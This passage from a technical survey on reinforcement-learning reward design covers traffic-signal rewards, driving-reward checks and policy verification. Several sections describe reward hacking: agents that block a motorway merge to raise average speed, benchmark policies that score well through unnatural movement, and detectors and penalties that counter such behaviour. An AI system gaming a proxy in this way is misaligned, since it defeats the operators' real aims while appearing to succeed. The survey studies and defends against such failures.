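| Fixed timetable | −5.7 | 85 |
| Earlier DQN agent | −30.6 | 167 |
| Threshold rule | −35.3 | 65 |

The threshold rule has the lowest reward but the second-shortest travel time. Frequent signal changes can't fully explain the low reward, because they lower it by at most 5 per decision. The waiting-time term is a more likely cause. When too few cars gather on a quiet road to trigger the rule, they wait a long time, and their penalty grows with every second, but they hardly affect the average travel time. An operator who worries about these drivers might want this penalty, but would then have a second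 goal besides average travel time.

### Queues that add up to travel time

Zheng, Zang and colleagues (2019) report in *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* that small changes in the reward weights can lead to dramatically different results. They plot travel time for several mixtures of queue length and waiting time. Both are correlated with travel time, yet the mixtures perform very differently, and there is no principled way to choose among them. They propose using queue length alone as the reward.

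Their argument is a matter of counting. If three cars wait ten seconds each, the queue is three cars long for ten seconds, and adding up its length second by second gives 30, the total waiting time. Let $q_{t,j}$ be the queue in lane $j$ at second $t$, $N$ the number of vehicles, $l$ the length of the road and $\mu$ the speed of an unhindered car. The average travel time is then

$$\bar T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t\sum_j q_{t,j} + \frac{l}{\mu} .$$

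The signals can't change the second term, so the policy that minimises the summed queues also minimises travel time.

This proof assumes that a car either stands still or moves at full speed. Counting every vehicle on the approach once per second, moving or not, makes that assumption unnecessary, because a car that spends 40 seconds there is counted 40 times. The reward can therefore penalize travel time as it accumulates, by subtracting one unit per vehicle per second, as long as no queue extends beyond the measured road.

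The proof also sets $\gamma = 1$. Suppose instead that $\gamma = 0.8$ per decision, as in IntelliLight, and that one car is waiting on a side road. Leaving it there forever gives a total discounted penalty of $1/(1-0.8) = 5$. If giving it a green light holds up four cars on the main road for two decisions, the penalty is $4 + 0.8 \times 4 = 7.2$, so the best policy under this reward never lets the car go. Without discounting, the penalty for its wait would eventually exceed the penalty for any such delay.

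Zheng and colleagues tested several rewards on steady traffic, giving the agent the same inputs each time. They tuned the ratio in every mixture. The table gives travel times in seconds.

| Reward | Alone | Mixed with queue length |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 105.6 | 40.0 |
| Waiting time | 37.3 | 34.9 |
| Number of vehicles | 33.2 | 33.5 |
| Queue length | 31.7 | – |

A mixture that gave the other term almost no weight should have matched queue length alone, so coarse tuning or chance could explain gaps of two or three seconds. The result for delay is too poor to explain that way. If delay is defined as in IntelliLight, it averages the speed within each lane and ignores how many vehicles the lane holds. One moving car in one lane and 20 stationary cars in another would then score the same as one stationary car and 20 moving cars.

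On recorded traffic at 12 intersections, the queue-length agent averaged 50 seconds, while IntelliLight averaged 70. The two agents differ in their inputs as well as their rewards, so the reward may explain only part of this gap.

### Pressure along a main road

With several intersections in a row, a short queue at one can mean a jam at the next. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *PressLight*, therefore reward each agent for keeping "pressure" low. For traffic moving from lane $l$ to lane $m$, pressure compares how full the two lanes are, and the reward subtracts its absolute value over all permitted movements:

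$$r = -\sum_{(l,m)} \left|\frac{x(l)}{x_{\max}(l)} - \frac{x(m)}{x_{\max}(m)}\right| ,$$

where $x$ is the number of vehicles in a lane and $x_{\max}$ the number it can hold.

The idea comes from a traffic-signal rule that gives green to the movements with the highest pressure. Traffic theorists had proved that this rule keeps queues bounded whenever any signal plan could. Wei and colleagues argue that an agent trained with their reward does the same, which maximises the number of vehicles served and so minimises travel time.

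The last step is the weakest, because two policies can both keep queues bounded even though one leaves much longer queues than the other. The formula also gives a pressure of zero both when every lane is 90% full and when the road is empty.

One test separates the effect of the reward from that of the inputs. It uses six intersections with heavy traffic and measures travel time in seconds.

| Agent | Steady traffic | Traffic with a peak |
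|---|---|---|
| IntelliLight's reward, basic inputs | 233 | 258 |
| IntelliLight's reward, inputs from neighbouring roads | 200 | 196 |
| Pressure reward, inputs from neighbouring roads | 160 | 185 |

Changing only the reward cut travel time by 20% in steady traffic and by 6% in traffic with a peak, where the better inputs helped far more than the better reward.

PressLight also passed a test with a known answer. For steady one-way traffic, the best plan is a "green wave", in which each light turns green just as cars arrive from the previous one. PressLight was the only method in the comparison that matched this plan's travel time and learned the right interval of about 30 seconds between lights.

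### Signal rewards since 2025

Rewards that sum many weighted indicators remain common. *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (2026) lists two earlier designs, from 2024 and 2025, with six indicators each. It also describes a reward that counts delayed travellers, including pedestrians and bus passengers, whereas a queue measured in vehicles counts a full bus the same as a car with one person in it.

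*Robust Single-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Regional Traffic Signal Control Under Demand Fluctuations* (2025) bases its reward on queue length alone, with no penalty for short queues and an extra penalty for long ones. This weakens the link to travel time, since an agent could leave short queues on every road without being penalized.

*A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control* (2026) adds waiting time to queue length in the reward so that a few vehicles don't wait indefinitely, like the car on the side road above. In a simulation of Monaco's irregular street network, however, the reward uses only queue length and so loses this protection for individual drivers. According to the paper, waiting times on roads of very different lengths can make the reward too variable for stable learning.

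A comparison in *Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control* (2026) also seems to involve the learner more than the reward. An agent penalised for waiting time ended with an average wait of 320.1 seconds, while one rewarded for reducing waiting time reached 4.4 seconds. Let $W_t$ be the waiting time at step $t$, and suppose that the first reward is $-W_{t+1}$ and the second is $W_t - W_{t+1}$. Over an unlimited future, the second adds up to

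$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\,(W_t - W_{t+1}) = W_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,W_{t+1} .$$

Apart from the constant $W_0$, this is the first agent's total multiplied by $1-\gamma$, so both rewards have the same best policy. Because the simulation ends, the second reward gives extra weight to the final waiting time, but that is unlikely to explain a seventyfold gap. The first agent probably failed to learn, perhaps because its penalties become very large once traffic backs up.

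### Three kinds of faulty proxy

A better learner would help in that case. On a simulated motorway, better learners made traffic worse. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents that drive a few of the cars, while a standard model of human driving controls the rest. The operator wants short commutes and little acceleration. The agents received proxy rewards, each faulty in one of three ways:

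- **Wrong weights.** The proxy contains the right quantities but misjudges their importance, for example by penalising acceleration too little.
- **Wrong measure.** The proxy represents the right concept by a different quantity, such as average speed instead of commute time. Pan and colleagues call this fault "ontological".
- **Too narrow a scope.** The proxy covers only part of the relevant area or period. A city that monitors speeds only on motorways may push congestion onto local streets.

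They tested nine proxies, four for traffic and the rest for pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and a video game. For each, they trained neural networks of increasing size and checked for a drop in the true reward, which scores how well the operator's actual aims are met.

| Fault | Proxies | True reward fell | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong measure | 4 | 3 | 2 |
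| Too narrow a scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Nine proxies are too few to rank the three faults. The count of harmful proxies also depends on how one makes an agent more capable. For example, the table counts the video-game proxy with wrong weights as harmless, but when Pan and colleagues trained an agent on it for longer, the agent's true reward rose and then fell.

### How average speed blocks a merge

The clearest failure comes from replacing commute time with average speed. Cars on a slip road have to merge onto a motorway, and the agent controls some of them. A merging car makes the cars behind it slow down. If it stops on the slip road instead, the motorway traffic keeps its speed. The stopped car lowers the average speed, but there are far more cars on the motorway, so the average can still rise.

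Suppose there are 20 cars on the motorway and two on the slip road. Merging slows every car to 24 metres per second, while blocking the slip road lets the motorway cars continue at 30.

| | Cars merge | First car on the slip road stops |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the 20 motorway cars | 24 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Speed of the 2 slip-road cars | 24 m/s | 0 |
| Average speed | 24 m/s | 27.3 m/s |
| Average time for the next kilometre | 42 s | grows without limit |

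With these numbers, blocking gives the higher average whenever merging would slow everyone by more than 2.7 metres per second. The proxy fails because speed can't fall below zero, so a stuck car lowers the total by at most 30 metres per second however long it waits, while its travel time keeps growing.

A penalty of one unit per second for every car that hasn't finished its kilometre would remove the fault. Blocking would save the motorway cars about 167 car-seconds in total, but the two stuck cars would cancel that saving once each was about 83 seconds later than if it had merged.

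### More capable agents, worse traffic

Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road, which raised average speed but lowered the true reward. Pan and colleagues call this change a phase transition because it happened abruptly at a certain network size. A designer who extrapolated from the smaller networks would have had little warning.

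The precision of the agent's actions matters as well as the size of its network. In another traffic test, the agent's acceleration commands were rounded to coarser or finer steps. Finer steps left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward.

The reward was equally faulty at every network size, but the smaller networks avoided harming traffic because they failed to find the policy that maximised it. Good behaviour from a weak agent is therefore poor evidence that a reward is sound. Scoring a hand-written policy that stops on the slip road would have exposed the fault before training.

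Researchers choose which reward counts as the true one. In the insulin task, Pan and colleagues treat the patient's health risk as the proxy and the cost of treatment as the true aim, for a patient who can't afford much insulin. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the same simulator with health as the true aim and a proxy that prioritizes the cost of insulin. In both studies, policies trained on the proxy alone performed poorly on the true aim.

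### Detecting an abnormal policy

An operator who can't measure the true reward might still notice that a policy behaves strangely. Pan and colleagues tested detectors that compare a new policy with a trusted one, which is a small or medium-sized network with acceptable results. Each detector runs the new policy, measures at regular intervals how differently the trusted policy would have acted in the same situation, and combines the differences into a score.

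The table shows how often each detector gave a randomly chosen bad policy a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would achieve 50%. Both detectors measure differences using the Hellinger distance. The first averages the differences over a run, and the second takes their range.

| Proxy | Bad policies | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81% | 76% |
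| Merge, too narrow a scope | 9 of 16 | 75% | 57% |
| Merge, speed instead of commute | 7 of 23 | 55% | 71% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 89% | 74% |
| Pandemic, political cost ignored | 6 of 13 | 60% | 88% |

Neither detector works well in every case, and the averaging detector hardly beats guessing on the blocked merge. The samples are also small. The first row has only 21 pairs, each with one bad and one acceptable policy, so one pair changes the result by almost five percentage points.

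Pan and colleagues also report F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of bad policies found. These scores make the detectors look better than they are. In the first row, both detectors score 0.824, but a detector that flagged every policy would score the same, because seven of the ten policies are bad.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw and colleagues use the trusted policy during training rather than to check finished policies. They also use it to define reward hacking. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates positively with the true reward in the situations that the trusted policy produces, and reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the trusted policy.

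Average speed fits this definition. In normal human driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. The two measures conflict when a car stops indefinitely on a slip road, which human drivers almost never do. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation for the merge task, but they measured it on the agents' driving.

The remedy is to penalise the agent for reaching situations that are rare under the trusted policy. Let $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ be the discounted share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, and $\mu_0(s,a)$ the same share for the trusted policy. The distance between them is

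$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s,a)\left(\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_0(s,a)} - 1\right) .$$

If trusted drivers spend 0.1% of the time standing on the slip road and the new policy spends 10%, that situation alone adds $0.1 \times 99 = 9.9$. The KL divergence, the usual measure in language model training, would add only $0.1 \times \ln 100 \approx 0.46$.

The agent then maximises its average proxy reward minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$. To see why this helps, rescale both rewards so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the trusted policy. If their correlation is $r$, the proxy equals $r$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times an unrelated remainder. Moving to a new policy can raise the average remainder by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Therefore

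$$\text{gain in true reward} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\text{gain in proxy reward} - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}\Big) .$$

If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward must have improved, but the bound doesn't guarantee that any policy makes it positive. The bound also requires the new policy to avoid anything the trusted policy never does, and an operator who can't measure the true reward has to guess $r$.

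Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on the motorway merge, with a trusted policy that imitates a standard model of human driving. The table gives the median true reward across five training runs, in thousands. Values closer to zero mean shorter commutes.

| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| Average speed, no penalty | −57.38 |
| Trusted policy | −2.28 |
| Average speed, KL penalty on actions only | −1.33 |
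| Average speed, $\chi^2$ penalty on states and actions | −1.15 |
| True reward | −0.93 |

Without a penalty, the trained policy did about 25 times as badly as the trusted policy. With the $\chi^2$ penalty, the agent achieved 84% of the improvement gained by training on the true reward. A penalty that compared only actions worked nearly as well here, but it brought little or no improvement in the pandemic and insulin tasks, where small differences in action can add up to very different states.

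Laidlaw and colleagues picked the best penalty strength for each method by looking at the true reward, which an operator usually can't do. The strength matters a great deal, as their full results for the $\chi^2$ penalty on states and actions show.

| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Median true reward (thousands) | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | −54.35 | 2.81 |
| 0.00002 | −1.35 | 30.28 |
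| 0.00004 | −1.15 | 0.06 |
| 0.0001 | −1.38 | 0.29 |
| 0.0002 | −1.85 | 0.29 |

At half the best strength, the median is still good, but the large spread means that at least one of the five runs performed very badly. At a quarter of the best strength, the penalty hardly helps. A penalty that is too strong does much less harm than one that is too weak, since even at five times the best strength the trained policy beats the trusted policy. An operator who has to guess should therefore start with a strong penalty and weaken it cautiously, if at all.

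The method needs a trusted policy that already serves people tolerably well, which a road agency or a factory often has in its current practice. It discourages useful departures from that policy as well as harmful ones. In the bearing study, for example, a fleet under a sound maintenance rule would almost never have six failed machines, so a policy that let them all fail would incur a very large penalty, even though it scores better under the cost formula.

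## Automated driving: checking a reward function before training

In the motorway merge, scoring a single hand-written policy would have exposed the faulty reward before any training. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) developed eight similar checks, most of which need only the reward formula and some arithmetic. They applied the checks to published rewards for self-driving cars, and every reward they studied in detail failed at least one.

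Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 papers, including every paper on reinforcement learning for automated driving that they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues when they began, plus several from respected venues for automated driving. They picked ten arbitrarily for close study and wrote to the authors for missing details. These ten were published from 2017 to 2020, so the results describe the field's early practice. For nine of them, Knox and colleagues could calculate the total reward of a whole trip. In the tenth paper's simulation, cars apparently can't crash.

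### Eight questions for a designer

| Check | Question to ask | Result in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the agent earn reward for a way of driving instead of a result, with no guarantee that this is harmless? | At least 13 of 19 shape behaviour |
| Ranking of trips | When people agree that one trip is better than another, does it earn more? | 7 of 9 fail |
| Break-even risk | At what crash probability does driving earn the same as staying parked, and would people accept that risk? | 9 of 9 fail |
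| Loopholes | Does a trained agent have a bad habit that raises its reward? | One mild case |
| Missing attributes | Does the reward leave out a result that people care about? | 10 of 10 fail |
| Redundant attributes | Do two terms count the same result? | No count |
| Trial and error | Did the designer adjust the reward until the agent behaved well? | 8 of 8 who described their process |
| Incomplete description | Could someone else rebuild the problem from the written account? | 9 of 10 fail |

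Failing one of the last three checks is only a warning. In an earlier version, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) treated missing attributes as a warning too.

Shaping usually rewards habits that tend to help, such as staying near the centre of the lane, but these habits can do harm in unusual situations. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Eight of the ten closely studied papers shaped the reward, and none of the eight gave a guarantee like the one Ng and colleagues proved for differences of potentials. Shaping terms remain common. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists rewards for heading, for smooth steering and for every time step without a collision, the last of which a car could also earn by staying parked.

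To look for missing attributes, Knox and colleagues compared each reward with a list of eight: progress, travel time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear, the passengers' experience and effects outside the car. They admit that judging what is missing is highly subjective. Their example of redundancy is a reward that penalises both collisions and repair costs, which counts damage to the car twice. A complete description includes the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end an episode. The bearing study showed that the length of an episode alone can decide whether repairs are worthwhile.

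To check for loopholes, they suggest comparing a trip that shows a bad habit with the same trip without it. They found no blatant cases, perhaps because designers had already removed them by trial and error. But their figures suggest that one reward for town driving has a loophole. The agent earns 7.5 per second for keeping its distance from other vehicles on an empty road, and it loses reward for departing from a target speed that it sets itself. A one-kilometre trip at 60 km/h earns about 550. If the agent lowers its target to 30 km/h, the trip takes twice as long and earns about 1,000.

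### Ranking whole trips

People find it easier to say which of two trips is better than to give a trip a score. A designer can therefore describe a few trajectories (everything that happens on a trip from start to finish), ask people to rank them, and add up the reward along each.

Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. They presume that any reasonable group of people would rather leave the car parked. The table gives the total reward for both cases and for a successful trip.

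| Reward designed for | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| A roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town driving, first design | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town driving, second design | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Town driving, third design | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Town driving, fourth design | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
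| Motorway driving | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| A racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

(For the crowd, the paper prints −515.71, which leaves out the car's speed at impact. The paper's later results match the full formula, which gives −2,342.)

Only the crowd and intersection rewards score the parked car above the crash. The racing game should be exempt because a crash there hurts nobody. The roundabout reward shows how the others go wrong. At 5 metres per second, the car receives a reward of 49 per second, while the penalties for crashing and leaving the lane total 11, so it makes up the penalties in less than a quarter of a second of driving. The car's main loss in a crash is the reward for the rest of the trip.

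The same check would have revealed the flaw in the bearing cost formula without any training. For most of the penalties tested, the formula ranks a fleet of six failed bearings above a fleet that works throughout, which few operators would agree with.

Designers can also ask people to rank services instead of single trips. If a car earns reward in proportion to the distance it covers towards the destination, a taxi service that always drops passengers off halfway earns as much on average as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the service that cancels.

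### How much crash risk a reward accepts

A reward can rank the three trips correctly and still encourage reckless driving, because real policies crash only some of the time. Let $q$ be the probability that a trip ends in a crash. Driving and staying parked earn the same on average when

$$G_{\text{park}} = (1-q)\,G_{\text{arrive}} + q\,G_{\text{crash}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{G_{\text{arrive}} - G_{\text{park}}}{G_{\text{arrive}} - G_{\text{crash}}} .$$

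Knox and colleagues call this the indifference point. If the car's actual crash probability is below $q$, driving earns more than parking.

The intersection reward is simple enough to work through. The agent loses 0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for reaching the other side. A successful crossing takes about 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and earns $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$. A crash halfway earns $-0.1 - 10 = -10.1$. A car that never moves runs into the time limit of 20 seconds, or 100 steps, and earns −1. Therefore

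$$q = \frac{0.8 - (-1)}{0.8 - (-10.1)} = \frac{1.8}{10.9} \approx 0.165 .$$

Driving earns more reward than waiting even if almost one crossing in six ends in a crash. At that rate, the success probability is 0.835, so the car completes about 5.06 crossings per crash, plus the half crossing that ends in the crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so the car covers $5.56 \times 0.02 \approx 0.11$ km per crash.

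The crowd reward is the most cautious of the nine, with a break-even of 1.02 km per crash. Knox and colleagues compared the break-even distances with how far people in the United States drive per police-reported crash. They estimated the crash rate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37. By this estimate, even those drivers travel about 2,000 times the crowd reward's break-even distance per crash.

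The comparison is rough because police reports miss many small collisions and a kilometre made up entirely of intersections is more dangerous than an ordinary one. But these problems can hardly explain a factor of 2,000, and nobody would cross an intersection if the chance of a crash were one in six.

The break-even risk also depends on settings that seem unrelated to safety. For intersections with a blocked view, the same paper allows 60 seconds instead of 20. The penalty for waiting then rises from 1 to 3, and if the other figures stay the same, the break-even crash probability rises from 16.5% to 35%. Knox and colleagues left out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. With the intersection paper's discount factor of 0.99, the break-even probability falls to about 13%.

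*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) still uses weak crash penalties. The agent gains 25 for a successful trip and loses 10 for hitting a vehicle or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. A parked car earns nothing for speed or progress. Counting only the end-of-trip amounts, driving therefore has a higher expected reward than staying parked until the crash probability reaches $25/35 = 71\%$ for vehicles or $25/40 = 63\%$ for pedestrians and cyclists. The reward for speed and progress raises both figures. Safe reinforcement learning often limits risk separately from the reward, so a car trained this way may drive much more carefully than these figures suggest.

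### The same calculation for a pump

The check also applies to service levels. In an invented example, a water company plans the upkeep of a pump over 100 weeks. The agent earns 1 for each week the pump works, and loses 10 for servicing it and 20 for a breakdown. Servicing prevents any breakdown during the 100 weeks, and a broken pump is out of use for five weeks.

| Course of events | Total reward |
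|---|---|
| No service, no breakdown | 100 |
| Service | 90 |
| No service, breakdown | 95 − 20 = 75 |

This ranking looks sensible. The service is the safe choice, like staying parked, so the break-even breakdown probability is

$$q = \frac{100 - 90}{100 - 75} = 40\% .$$

A perfect learner would skip the service for any pump with a breakdown risk below 40%. At that risk, a pump is out of use for two weeks in 100 on average, so a policy can maximize the reward with an availability of 98%.

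Suppose the company's service-level target is 99.9%. It can then allow an average of only 0.1 lost weeks per pump, which corresponds to a breakdown risk of $0.1/5 = 2\%$. For the reward to break even at that risk, a breakdown has to reduce it by $10/0.02 = 500$ in total. The five lost weeks account for 5 of this, so the penalty should be 495 instead of 20.

### What happens when experts adjust rewards by hand

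Few designers seem to do such calculations. All eight research groups that described their process to Knox and colleagues had written down a weighted sum and adjusted it until the agent drove well enough. Knox and colleagues accept this when the designer adjusts only a separate shaping term, or when the designer learns something new about the goal from the agent's behaviour.

Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), watched 30 people design reward functions by trial and error. The participants came from four US universities and had studied or used reinforcement learning, and most were doctoral students. Each had an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal was to avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and it had a 10% chance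 of becoming thirsty at each step. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

A reward of 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise was correct, and every algorithm available to participants could learn from it. But 97% of participants added rewards for something else, usually for not being thirsty, and 53% submitted a reward whose optimal policy was wrong in at least one layout of the grid. Most of these faulty rewards worked when the food and water were close together and failed when they were in opposite corners.

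The main cause was that 83% of participants rated situations one at a time. One of them gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The optimal policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, because the agent earns 0.3 on most steps there, while walking to the food risks several steps at −1 if it gets thirsty on the way. The participant would have seen the mistake by comparing the total reward for an episode spent at the water with the total for one spent fetching food.

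Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of the participants they could assess had fitted their reward too closely to one algorithm. This figure is less convincing. They counted anyone who had tried and dropped a reward that beat their final one under any of three standard algorithms, by only four steps without hunger per 200-step episode. With several rewards and three algorithms to compare, chance alone would produce some cases.

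Their computer experiments give stronger evidence. They trained agents on 5,196 rewards with different discount factors and learning rates, and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. The rankings barely agreed from one setting to another, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12. A reward tuned with one discount factor may therefore work poorly with another.

### Turning the ranking check into a score

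A ranking check that only passes or fails gives a designer little help in improving a reward. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, therefore measure the degree of agreement. If the reward orders $P$ pairs of trajectories as a person does and $Q$ pairs the other way round, the score without ties is

$$\frac{P-Q}{P+Q} ,$$

which runs from −1 to 1. They call it the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, and the full formula also adjusts for ties.

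The score can also cover risk. In their driving example, arriving earns 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. A policy that arrives nine times in ten and otherwise crashes earns 4 on average, which puts it above staying parked. If a person prefers staying parked to that policy but otherwise agrees with the reward's ranking, five of the six pairs match and the score is $(5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$.

This also shows a weakness of the score: it counts all pairs equally. If the designer had compared 20 pairs and only this one were wrong, the score would be 0.90, even though the reward still favours a car that crashes on one trip in ten. Designers should look at which pairs are wrong as well as how many.

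Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested the score on 11 practitioners, who set eight reward weights for landing a simulated spacecraft without training any agents. All 11 could see whether their weights gave the higher total reward to the landing that an expert preferred, and six also saw the score. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts for the group that saw the score and 20% for the other group. The 43-point gap is weak evidence because its standard error is about 27 points, although a one-sided rank test gave p = 0.042. The group that saw the score also reported a 30% lower workload, but still changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the other group.

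### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now do this trial-and-error adjusting at a much larger scale. In a typical system, a model reads a description of the task and writes several reward functions as code. The system trains an agent on each one, and the model revises the best reward using the results. Eureka, an early example, searched through hundreds of candidates with GPT-4, according to *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026).

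*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods on simulated robots. In one round of Eureka, the model wrote eight rewards for pressing a button. All eight ran without errors, but the success rates of the agents trained on them ranged from 0% to 89%. Later rounds brought less and less improvement, probably because most of the rewards were weighted sums and the model mainly adjusted the weights. REvolve was the most consistent of the six methods. *DriveMind* (2025) describes how REvolve is used in driving, where candidate rewards are tested on drives that people have annotated, and warns that the resulting code can be brittle.

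Some systems use the ranking check to avoid wasted training. One called CARD stores trajectories from earlier rounds and tests whether a new reward ranks the successful ones above the failures. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) similarly used the alignment coefficient to filter rewards for a racing game. In a later test with up to 400 comparisons, the coefficient reliably predicted which trained agents would win further comparisons only when it was calculated from enough of them. The main experiments had gathered ten comparisons per round for at most four rounds, so the filter probably had little effect. A handful of comparisons can expose a gross error, such as ranking a crash above a parked car, but choosing between two plausible rewards takes many more.

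Automation also makes the score used to pick winners more important, because a system that keeps whichever reward leads to the highest score will also keep rewards that produce faulty but high-scoring behavior. In the robot comparison, two of the researchers watched the trained agents. On a set of humanoid tasks, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling, but the two researchers judged the movement in all nine unnatural. Two policies written by hand, one that hops facing backwards and one that rocks in place, earned about as much. These involve no learning, so the fault lies in the benchmark's reward. On another task, a robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

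### When a sound reward trains badly

A reward function can pass every check and still be nearly impossible to learn from. The collision penalty in the intersection reward would have to rise from 10 to roughly 180,000 before the best policy had to be even as safe as the drunk teenage drivers. An untrained agent crashes often, so with this penalty it would soon learn, correctly, to stay parked, and would then get no practice. Designers may have chosen small penalties for this reason.

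Knox and colleagues reply that the right penalty for a beginner is too small for a good driver, so a penalty chosen to help early training can't also define the goal. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or training with a small penalty that gradually rises to its full value. They leave testing both remedies to future work.

Booth and colleagues show that the difficulty of learning from a reward can depend on the learning algorithm. A reward from one of their participants had the correct optimal policy, at least in the easier layouts. Over 30 training runs of about a million steps each, DQN agents averaged about 139,000 steps without hunger under this reward, while A2C agents averaged about 15,000, a difference that no check on the reward alone could have predicted.

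The checks still help the designer decide what to change. If an agent trains badly on a reward that has passed them, the designer has good reason to change the algorithm, the starting policy or the simulation before changing the goal. Booth and colleagues recommend writing the reward twice, once to define the task and once as a training aid that the designer may adjust freely. The designer judges every trained policy by the first version, so that version has to pass the checks. The tenfold failure penalty in the bearing study was a training aid of this kind, but Lee and colleagues judged the policies by the original cost formula, which fails the ranking check.

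## A network of three bridges: checking a policy after training

Checks on a reward can expose a faulty goal before training, but they can't show what a particular trained agent will do. In *COOL-MC*, Dennis Gross examined a trained agent directly, using a tool of the same name. The tool combines a finished policy with a model of the world and calculates the exact probability of any event the user describes, such as a bridge failing within 20 years.

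The agent, trained with PPO, maintains the three bridges used to illustrate the Markov decision process. Each year, it can do nothing to a bridge (cost 0) or choose minor maintenance (1), major maintenance (2) or replacement (4). Each bridge starts with a rating of 7, 8 or 9 and fails if its rating reaches 0. The bridges share a budget of 10, which refills every four years, and unspent money doesn't carry over. An untreated bridge loses at most one point a year, and tends to lose points faster as its condition worsens.

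Most of the deterioration rates are invented. Only those for ratings 4 to 7 come from an earlier study, where they describe the stay cables of a single bridge. The percentages below are therefore exact for the model but aren't estimates for real bridges.

### What a failure costs the agent

If the year's maintenance costs $c$ in total, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 - c/12 & \text{if the run continues} \\ 0 & \text{if the run ends.} \end{cases}$$

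A run ends when any bridge fails or when year 20 is over. Replacing all three bridges would cost 12, which the budget never covers, so a year of survival earns between 0.17 and 1. (The paper gives the lower limit as 0.5, but a cost of 10 leaves only $1 - 10/12$.)

The formula contains no failure penalty, so after a failure the agent loses only the rewards it would have earned in the remaining years, at most 1 a year. The next table expresses this loss as a number of bridge replacements, each of which lowers the reward by $4/12$. It uses the study's discount factor of 0.99 and counts from the year of the failure.

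| Year in which a bridge fails | Largest possible loss of reward | The same loss in replacements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.4 | 52 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 29 |
| 15 | 4.9 | 15 |
| 19 | 1.0 | 3 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

The last step always earns 0, so neither a failure nor the cost of a repair in year 20 affects the total. Here, as in the road study, the end date matters far more than discounting, which Lee and colleagues blamed for the neglect of their bearings.

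An agent that learned to maximize this reward perfectly would therefore stop maintaining sound bridges towards the end of the run. With five years left, a bridge rated 6 can't fail before the run ends, so any work on it only lowers the reward. The formula would also fail the ranking check from the driving study, because a network that reaches year 20 with no maintenance and all three bridges one point from failure earns more than one that the agent has kept in excellent condition.

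### From a policy to exact probabilities

The trained network always picks the same action in a given state, so only chance determines what happens next. With the policy fixed, the decision problem becomes a Markov chain, a set of states with known probabilities of moving between them. COOL-MC builds this chain by starting from the initial ratings, looking up the policy's action in each state, adding every state that can follow, and repeating until no new states appear.

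Let $x(s)$ be the probability that a bridge fails at some point after state $s$. It is 1 if a bridge has already failed and 0 if year 20 is over without a failure. For every other state,

$$x(s) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, x(s') ,$$

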